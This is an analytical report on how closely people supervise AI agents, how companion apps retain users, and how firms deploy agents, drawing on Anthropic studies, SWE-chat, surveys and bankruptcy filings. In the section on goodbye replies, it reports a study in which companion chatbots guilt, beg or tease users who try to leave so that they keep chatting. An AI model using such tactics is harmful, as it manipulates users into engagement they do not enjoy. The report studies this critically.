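Codex users now give their agent bigger jobs, but the size of a job doesn't show how closely people supervise it. Most of the evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic, which has logs from three products it sells: its coding agent, Claude Code; its chatbot, Claude.ai; and its API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers have a Claude model read and label the transcripts, so they can't check most of the labels themselves.

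### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users give the agent more independence as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users can still step in when something goes wrong with auto-approve on, and interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

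These trends are compatible because interrupting isn't simply a sign of distrust. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix that takes ten actions, and the seventh would edit the wrong file. With manual approval, she clicks "yes" six times and then "no". With auto-approve, she can catch the same mistake without those clicks by watching the agent and interrupting when it opens the wrong file. She may even supervise better with auto-approve, because it's easy to stop reading what you approve when nearly all of it is harmless.

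Supervision could also get worse without changing these figures, because a mistake that nobody notices doesn't cause an interruption. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to correct Claude or give it missing technical context, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had enough help to continue on their own. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

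People with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. Many may have wanted to delegate from the start, while people who disliked working this way may have quit. Others may have taken a while to find the setting. The doubling therefore probably overstates how much a typical user changes with practice. Even these heavy users apparently kept some manual approval in more than half of their sessions.

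Anthropic's staff needed to step in less as its models improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Nobody can approve every step at that volume, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents.

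Anthropic found a similar pattern among businesses that use its API. People had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean people trust agents more with harder work.

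Nearly half of the actions on the API were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Because code is easy to test, programmers' habits are weak evidence about how people would supervise an agent that sends payments.

### The longest runs

The most quoted result of the autonomy study is that the 99.9th percentile of how long Claude Code works before it stops rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than this percentile. Over the same months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

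In a sample of 10,000 turns, the ten or so longest determine the 99.9th percentile. If a dozen people start giving the agent hour-long jobs, that percentile can pass 45 minutes even if the other 9,988 turns don't change. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, so at most about one session in 250 includes a turn this long.

The rise is still good evidence about the most enthusiastic users. Anthropic points out that it was smooth. If the models' abilities were the only limit, we would expect a jump at each model release. These users were apparently learning to trust the agent with longer tasks, or finding more ambitious ones.

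The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, bringing in a broader mix of people, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, the measure fell partly because more people wanted the product, which makes it a poor gauge of overall demand.

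Anthropic also compares the longest turns with an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That is a person's working time, while the 45 minutes are the agent's, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that users give agents less independence than they could handle. An agent that works quickly might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. The estimates of human time for Codex requests are more comparable with METR's.

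### Who makes the decisions

An agent's independence also depends on who makes the decisions, since an agent can run for an hour without deciding anything important. In Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions.

This split varies with how many actions the agent takes per instruction, but less than one might expect. Claude still took about eight actions per instruction when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The percentages depend on how the model classifies decisions. For example, when someone asks for a bakery website, choosing which pages to include could reasonably count as planning or execution.

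Experts got more than twice as many actions from each instruction as novices did, but much of this gap comes from differences in their work. Among sessions with the same kind of task, estimated value, month, model family and type of occupation, each step up the five-level expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over four steps that adds up to about 40% more, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The remaining gap therefore shows that people who supervise well also delegate more, and is weaker evidence about subject knowledge alone.

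The study covers only interactive sessions. It leaves out scripts that send Claude Code a single prompt and collect the result, along with use through other companies' code editors. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Nobody is there to make decisions during a scripted job, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions across all Claude Code use than in these sessions.

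In the interactive sessions, people delegated a wider range of work over time. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, while writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to about 20%. Users in other occupations had verified success in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for those in software. A lack of programming skill is therefore a smaller obstacle to delegating technical work than people might expect from the product's name.

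### How often users correct coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the only large public record of such sessions, and it comes from outside the companies. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a program that logs their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. The data cover more than 700 projects and 229,000 prompts, and about 69% come from Claude Code. The researchers used AI models to label the prompts, as Anthropic does, but they could also read the transcripts and compare the labels with people's judgements.

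In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Much more often, they let it finish and then objected, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after 45.7% of prompts. Interruptions and these objections together affected 50.2% of prompts.

These rates were similar however much of the code the agent wrote. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Developers who let the agent write all or nearly all the code still pushed back on nearly half of its work, so they were evidently still judging what it produced.

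Better agents would eliminate many complaints such as "the login button still doesn't work", which users would presumably be happy never to send again. People would still make corrections because they had changed their minds or had strong views about style. The frequency of objections therefore doesn't show that people like being in charge. Users who push back may also be satisfied with the result. A model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, and people gave scores in that range to a similar share of the sessions they rated.

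In another 25% of sessions, the developer wrote all the saved code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding bugs. The most common specific request in the whole dataset was for help understanding existing code, at 18% of prompts. Some people evidently use agents much like chatbots, so counting users of coding agents overstates how many want to delegate coding.

Vibe coding is also more expensive and introduces more security weaknesses, which makes its growth more striking. The median vibe coding session used $2.71 worth of AI for every 100 lines saved, compared with $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of the code. Developers may think the effort they save is worth it, but they may also have subscriptions that hide the extra cost,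 or not know about the weaknesses. The cost figures also leave out time that people spend coding outside the session, so they understate the cost of working together.

Baumann and colleagues' results differ from Anthropic's on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that in SWE-chat it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Later versions of Claude may ask less, or the two studies may count questions differently. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and they may write clearer instructions than most people. If agents do seldom ask, users have to supervise them more than they would choose to.

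### Automation and augmentation on Claude.ai

The longest-running measure of delegation comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January report, describes five patterns of use, which fall into two groups. A Claude model assigns each conversation to one pattern.

Automation consists of:

- **Directive:** the user gives Claude a task, and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth.
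- **Feedback loop:** the user automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed.

Augmentation consists of:

- **Learning:** the user asks for information or an explanation.
- **Task iteration:** the user and Claude work on a task together over several rounds.
- **Validation:** the user asks for feedback on their own work.

A few conversations fit none of these categories. Feedback loops and task iteration are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which many readers would call iteration.

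These groups, like "asking" and "doing" in the ChatGPT studies, don't correspond neatly to demand for tools and agents. For example, Anthropic notes that translating a paragraph counts as automation but leaves Claude very little to decide.

The table follows the shares in four of Anthropic's samples.

| Sample | Claude.ai: augmentation | Claude.ai: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
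| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 47% at most | Sharply lower |

Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, and Anthropic took this as a sign that people were delegating more as models improved. The share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% since January. By November it had fallen to 32%, and augmentation was ahead again. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* reports an augmentation share of 53% for February 2026, nearly the same as in November.

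It's unlikely that people's wish to delegate rose for seven months and then partly reversed in three. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation, memory and saved instructions may have encouraged people to work with Claude over several rounds. It also switched the model that classifies the conversations from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It says such changes usually have modest effects, but automation changed by only four points between August and November. Each sample also covered a single week, so what people happened to be doing that week could account for a few points.

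The measured level of automation also depends on which products people use. Coding and similar tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. If programmers were moving their delegated work to Claude Code, Claude.ai would show less automation even while they were delegating more.

Changes in who uses Claude.ai could have a similar effect. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) shows that in February, automation made up 41.5% of conversations for experienced users (those who had signed up at least six months earlier) and 49.8% for everyone else. If many new people joined and experienced users' share of all conversations fell from a half to a quarter, overall automation would rise by about two points, half the size of the autumn swing, even if nobody changed their habits.

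More demanding work may explain both why experienced Claude.ai users delegate less and why experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions, two results that seem to conflict. On Claude.ai, experienced users had more work conversations (49%, compared with 42%), and a difficult report takes more rounds than a haiku. A model also rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were almost identical, at 3.40 for experienced users and 3.42 for the others. Experienced users therefore talked to Claude more without giving it noticeably less freedom.

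*Learning curves*, Anthropic's March 2026 report, concludes that the most advanced users are more likely to iterate, contrary to what the company had suggested a year earlier. Their success rate was also about three percentage points higher than that of other users doing the same narrowly defined task. Practice could explain this, but so could survivorship, because people who get poor results are more likely to leave within six months. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't assume that chatbot users will hand over more whole tasks as they gain experience.

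### Automation through the API

Businesses that use Claude through the API seem much more eager to delegate work than people who use Claude.ai. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of the businesses' API use was automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. In November, 64% of API use was directive, twice the share on Claude.ai.

Some of this gap comes from how Anthropic records the data. Anthropic classifies whole conversations on Claude.ai, but API requests arrive with nothing to link them, so each API record is one prompt and one response. If an analyst asks for a summary of a contract and then for five revisions, that is one conversation with a lot of back-and-forth on Claude.ai, but it could appear in the API data as six separate records, several of which look like complete tasks.

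Although API use was also more automated, Anthropic found that Claude.ai users gave Claude more freedom to decide, on average, and brought longer tasks. Their tasks would have taken a person an estimated 3.1 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. A firm that has Claude sort incoming emails into fixed categories, for example, has automated a job, but Claude decides only which label fits. The high API figures are good evidence that businesses want AI inside routine software, but much weaker evidence that they want agents that plan.

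In February 2026, the share of API use classified as automation fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified. This is plausible because of how Anthropic samples the API. If more requests come from coding agents, for example, the sample will include more exchanges from the middle of long jobs, and the classifier may label these as collaboration even when the user delegated the whole job at the start. So the fall doesn't show that firms have lost interest in automation, nor did the earlier 77% figure show that they wanted autonomous agents.

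### The same task in two products

Anthropic's June 2026 report, *Cadences*, more directly compares Claude Code with conversations in the chatbot and in Cowork, another Anthropic product that can work on its own for hours. It rates Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale, from "none" to "extreme". Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 types of output, including blog posts, scripts and presentations. The average difference was 0.37 points.

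About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code, and the rest came from the different mix of things they made there. With the same mix on both sides, the gap would still have been about a quarter of a point, which is fairly small on a scale that spans four points. The gap between Claude Code and the chatbot alone is probably larger, because Cowork is itself an agent.

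The gap is much larger for blog posts and articles. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt, although Anthropic describes the underlying requests as similar. In chat and Cowork, 81% of the blog posts and articles were for work, so the gap isn't simply between hobbyists and professionals.

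Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more to Claude's autonomy than the model does, because better models don't explain most of the average gap. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used Sonnet, a less capable class, Claude still had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code.

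Product design surely affects how much people delegate, but this evidence doesn't prove that they will delegate once they have a product that lets them. A chatbot returns a draft and waits, which invites a comment, and the user may have to supply background one message at a time. Claude Code can read a folder of earlier posts, write a new one, check it against the instructions and save it before the user says anything more. If product design is the explanation, many of the 13 rounds are a chore created by the chatbot's design, and people would happily skip them.

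Differences in who uses each product, and for what, could produce the same figures. People may open Claude Code when they already know what a post should say or need 50 posts for a shop's website, and open a chat when they are still working out what they think. Some of the single-prompt sessions may also come from scripts, with nobody waiting to reply. In the survey that accompanies the report, people who used Claude in more automated ways also expected AI to take on more of their work, which is what we'd see if people who like delegating choose products that suit it.

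Taste is the hardest explanation to test because the same person's taste may vary from post to post. A marketing manager might gladly delegate a product announcement but want to argue over every sentence of an essay published under her own name. Her 13 rounds on the essay would then be part of what she wanted from the product.

The figures fit a mixture of all three, and Anthropic's comparison can't separate them because people chose which product to use. Comparing similar posts that the same person wrote in each product would help, though that person would still have chosen where to write each one. A better test would give randomly chosen chat users a button that hands the whole post over to the AI, and measure how many press it, keep the result and press it again.

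## What companion app retention shows

When someone goes through 13 rounds with a chatbot to produce a blog post, it's hard to tell whether the back-and-forth was a chore or part of what they wanted. Companion app users more clearly want the conversation, because it is the product. They delegate almost no work to the apps, so if they use them heavily, heavy use of an AI product isn't enough to show that people want agents.

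### Users and time spent

The best-documented companion app is Character.AI, where people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. In 2025 its then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said users spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram, and reports that Character.AI had 20 million monthly users.

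The 80-minute figure probably covers only the days when people use the app. Later in 2025 the company reported more than 6 million daily users, who averaged 70 to 80 minutes each. They make up about 30% of its 20 million monthly users, so the average across all monthly users is only 21 to 24 minutes a day.

Companies that sell companions and chatbots rarely publish the same measures, so there are few fair comparisons between them. Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* offers one, because Apptopia estimated the use of both apps. It found that ChatGPT had 55% of the daily users of AI apps, but that users of Character.AI, the companion app, were the most engaged, at over two hours a day.

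None of these figures is a retention rate, and an app's remaining users can spend hours a day on it even if most people who try it soon leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says that many companion apps have sessions as long as gaming platforms do but lose many of their users in the long run. Sensor Tower's two-week estimates for Muse are better evidence of retention than the figures above.

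Companion app data also exclude people who use a general chatbot for company. *AI's Secret 31% Find Friends With These 5 Tools* (Chen, 2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 27% of US adult internet users engaged socially or emotionally with systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. That category is broad and may include people who did so only once.

### After the age limit

In October 2025, facing lawsuits over alleged harm to children, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day or less.

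The company had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in DoNews' *赛道顶流陨落，国内玩家“折戟”，AI陪伴何去何从？*. If that is a monthly count, like the earlier 20 million, the audience had shrunk by 40%.

The ban probably explains some of the fall, since most users were Gen Z or younger. But adults also had reasons to leave. 404 Media reported that Character.AI had replaced several models that users liked, filled the app with ads, added content filters and made people verify their age. There seem to be no public figures on use by age before and after the ban, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

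Even a precise figure for teenagers would mostly measure their access to the app. Knowing what they did next would be more useful. If most moved to another companion app, that would suggest they strongly want this kind of conversation. If they stopped using companion apps, the habit was probably weaker than 80 minutes a day suggests.

### What users pay

Character.AI's users spent a lot of time on the app but, on average, very little money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from a court declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and total revenue, including ads, peaked at $5.3 million. With 12 million users, that is at most 44 cents per user per month. These figures are more trustworthy than most in this market because a company in bankruptcy court has little reason to make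 its business look better than it is. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from the investment research firm Sacra, gives a similar estimate of $30 million a year in recurring revenue, or $2.5 million a month, from roughly 20 million monthly users.

Computing alone cost Character.AI an average of $7 million a month from January to August 2026, more than its best month's revenue. The company also blamed legal costs for its bankruptcy, but it said the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In December it chose a buyer for the platform, which will continue to operate. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023, and the winning bid was worth just over $32 million, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

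Low spending doesn't prove that users cared little about the app, because many were teenagers with little money and the free version may have been enough for them. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps as a group took in $150 million on mobile devices from January to March 2026, over 12 times their total for the same months of 2023. Character.AI would have earned only about a tenth of that in three months as good as its best. So a fair number of people will pay for AI that does no work for them.

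### Companions that remember or make the first move

A personal agent differs from a chatbot partly in taking the initiative, so it would be useful to know whether people like companions that do this. There is very little public evidence on this question.

Memory is the best-documented of the relevant features. Chen writes that apps such as Character.AI and Replika recall earlier conversations and personal details, and that users describe the result as more like a relationship than a tool. That is a plausible reason for users to return, but this evidence doesn't show whether apps with memory retain more users than apps without it.

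Memory can also keep people using a companion app they don't enjoy. Suppose a woman has spent six months telling a companion about her divorce. She may stay even if she now finds the conversations dull, because she would have to explain it all again to another app. An agent that has learned someone's preferences and stores their logins is similarly hard to leave.

Some companions also send the first message, but no public experiment seems to have tested whether this raises retention. A company could easily run one by turning these messages off for a random group of users and counting how many still open the app a month later.

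If the messages did raise retention, that would still be weak evidence of demand for agents, because people may well want a companion that checks in on them without wanting an agent that acts for them. A companion that asks "How did your interview go?" needs only permission to send a notification. An agent that reschedules the interview needs access to the user's email and calendar, and can do real damage if it gets the date wrong.

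### Replies to people who say goodbye

The best experiments on how a companion's behaviour affects engagement concern the end of the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to simulate the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app.

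Two of the researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies emotionally manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The "manipulative" category is broad. About a third of the replies in it suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. The audit also can't show whether the companies wanted these replies or whether their models learned them from fiction and role-play.

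To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other adults read a short exchange that ended with one of six replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The replies were the same as in the first experiment, except that the neutral goodbye was plainer.

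The table shows the average results. The effect size is the difference in time from the neutral goodbye, in standard deviations.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Effect size (time) | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | – | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 1.02 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 74 |
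| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's reported increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages after the hint. In absolute terms, the hint added about 82 seconds and three or four messages.

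People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% seemed to be replying out of politeness. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious than the neutral goodbye did, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing more than those who got the neutral goodbye. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

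The hint would also be the hardest reply for a company to recognise as a problem, because it kept people longest and didn't significantly raise their intention to quit. Begging and "grabbing" kept people for less time and made them much more likely to say they would leave the app.

These experiments measured how long people kept chatting after saying goodbye, so they don't show whether anyone would have come back the next day. The participants were paid, had never talked to Jessie before, and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The hint also invited a response, while the neutral reply ended the conversation. An innocent question such as "What are you doing tomorrow?" might have kept people nearly as long, but the researchers didn't test one. The results are still good evidence that a small design change can increase engagement without increasing enjoyment.

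### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied the chatbot's mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the conversation topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

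The voice versions at first seemed to limit loneliness and dependence better than text, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot a lot. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

Only the first two of these results come from comparing the groups the researchers assigned. Participants chose how much to chat, so the link between heavy use and loneliness could mean that chatting makes people lonely or that lonely people chat more. The trial compared versions of a chatbot only with each other, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the trial, reports that participants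 received $100 for completing the study, so their staying for four weeks isn't evidence of demand.

*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), an earlier survey of 404 regular companion users, found no direct link between use and loneliness. Loneliness was instead related to neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use. This may not contradict the trial. If heavy use harms people by becoming problematic, a model that includes problematic use could hide the effect. The survey also left out anyone who had tried a companion and stopped using it.

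Among heavy users in the trial, conversations about non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence. People can therefore become dependent on a chatbot without treating it as a friend. Someone could come to rely on it for advice about recipes and spreadsheets, and return every day, without ever wanting an agent to order the food or send the spreadsheet.

### What retention says about agents

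High retention shows that people find a product worth returning to at its current price, even if only out of curiosity, but it doesn't show which feature they return for. Personal agents such as Muse can chat and message users first, as some companions do, so part of their retention may have nothing to do with delegation. A company could test this by randomly selecting some users and temporarily removing their agents' ability to act, while leaving conversation, memory and notifications unchanged. If nearly all of those users kept coming back, it would show that they had been returning for something other than the agents' actions.

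Time spent is an even less useful measure, because a good agent should take little of the user's time. Suppose someone chats with a companion for 80 minutes a day and spends two minutes a day checking an agent that saves her an hour of paperwork. She spends 40 times as long with the companion, but she might give it up before she gives up the agent. If the agent improves and she starts checking it only once a week, her measured use of it will fall sharply.

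Low retention is ambiguous too. Someone who stops using an agent because it booked the wrong flight may still want to delegate just as much. Other people only occasionally have a job worth handing over. Someone whose agent handles a house move perfectly might have no reason to open it again for years.

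## How firms deploy agents

A firm's agent can work for years without anyone opening an app, so daily user counts and retention are poor measures of business demand. A better measure is how far the firm has gone in deploying the agent. Headlines about "adoption" often treat four stages as one: experimenting with an agent, paying for it, running it in production (on real work for real users), and letting it act unsupervised.

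Suppose an insurer tests an agent on 50 old claims in January, buys it in March, and from June has it draft decisions that a claims handler approves. A survey about pilots would count the insurer as an adopter in January, spending data would count it in March, and a survey about production would count it in June. Even then, the agent wouldn't settle any claims alone, and the insurer might never want it to.

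### Official surveys

Official surveys cover a broad range of firms, but most measure AI use in general and very few count agents. The US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% of businesses said yes for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. Larger firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

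The question lists "virtual agents" as an example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a shop whose chatbot recites its opening hours would give the same answer as one whose agent issues refunds. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so earlier figures are lower for reasons unrelated to demand. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI". This change could again make the figures harder to compare over time.

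The Census Bureau asked firms what they do with AI in a longer questionnaire that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, or roughly 10% of those asked. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks, meaning that it neither replaced existing tasks nor created new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

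Adoption rates elsewhere are similar or somewhat higher. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier (Cyprus Mail, 2025). ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that 35% of UK firms of that size used AI in June 2026, though only 10% of those using AI said they used it extensively.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the few official surveys to count agent use. It surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, before many of today's agents existed. Of these businesses, 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, so about 1% of all the businesses used agents. Among the businesses using AI, 2% said nobody checked its output, but 85% used it for text, so checking often just meant reading a draft.

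Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) combines "virtual agents or chat bots" in one category, so its figures for AI systems that make decisions are more informative about agents. In spring 2026, 13.7% of businesses using AI had such a system, up from 5.7% a year before. AI use also rose, from 12.2% to 19.2% of businesses, so the share of all businesses with a decision-making system nearly quadrupled, from about 0.7% to 2.6%. The survey had no question about whether a person approves the decisions.

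The share of US businesses that expect to use AI has recently been close to the share that later do. In late 2025, over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. There is no similar record for agents, so it's unclear how much weight to give firms' plans to deploy them.

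### Spending data and commercial surveys

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Ramp, whose platform businesses use to manage spending, found that 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. Its customers are evidently more likely than most businesses to pay for AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, describes the figure as more than half of "all businesses". That can't be right if the Census estimate is even roughly correct, because it would mean that more than twice as many businesses pay for AI as use it.

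The payments also cover every kind of AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that they leave out free tools and don't show whether anyone used what the firm bought. Benaich invests in AI companies, so he has little reason to understate their sales.

Surveys of executives find higher rates of AI use, but the firms they count as users may use it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a report by Federal Reserve economists, found that 61% of service firms in the New York region used AI in August 2026. Among those firms, the median share of workers using it was only 17%.

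*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) is the most useful commercial survey on agents. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents.

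"Scaling" is self-reported, and someone in a bank's IT department may know little about its branches. The question also doesn't cover supervision. McKinsey has an interest in a booming market, but that doesn't explain why the figure rose at large organisations and stayed flat at smaller ones. Large organisations have more repetitive work over which to spread the cost of setting up an agent, so we'd expect this gap if set-up costs matter. Another sign of real demand is that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

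Other surveys show how easily the stages blur together:

- CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 executives at large enterprises. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that 65% said their organisation already used agents, while 81% described adoption as fully scaled or actively expanding. If both shares are of all 500, at least 16% were expanding their use of something they didn't use.
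- PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* reports that 31% of technology companies in its survey of product chiefs were "piloting or using" agents, which could mean anything from a two-week trial to a permanent system.
- The investment firm Georgian found that 44% of Canadian companies that sell software to businesses had adopted agentic AI, compared with 67% across the US, UK and Israel, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows*. The 44% is more than twice the share of all Canadian businesses that use any AI, so software companies are a poor guide to the rest.

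### How many let agents act alone

Only a few surveys cover the last stage, and most of their respondents work with software. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, and that daily use rose from 14% to 37%. But 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to systems, and 63% rarely or never let agents run fully autonomously.

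SecurityBrief UK's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) took this to mean that most organisations limit agents' autonomy. But the survey counted individuals, and a developer who approves each step may work for a firm that doesn't require it. More than a third of respondents also appear to let an agent run on autopilot sometimes, even though the report describes this as a risk users won't take.

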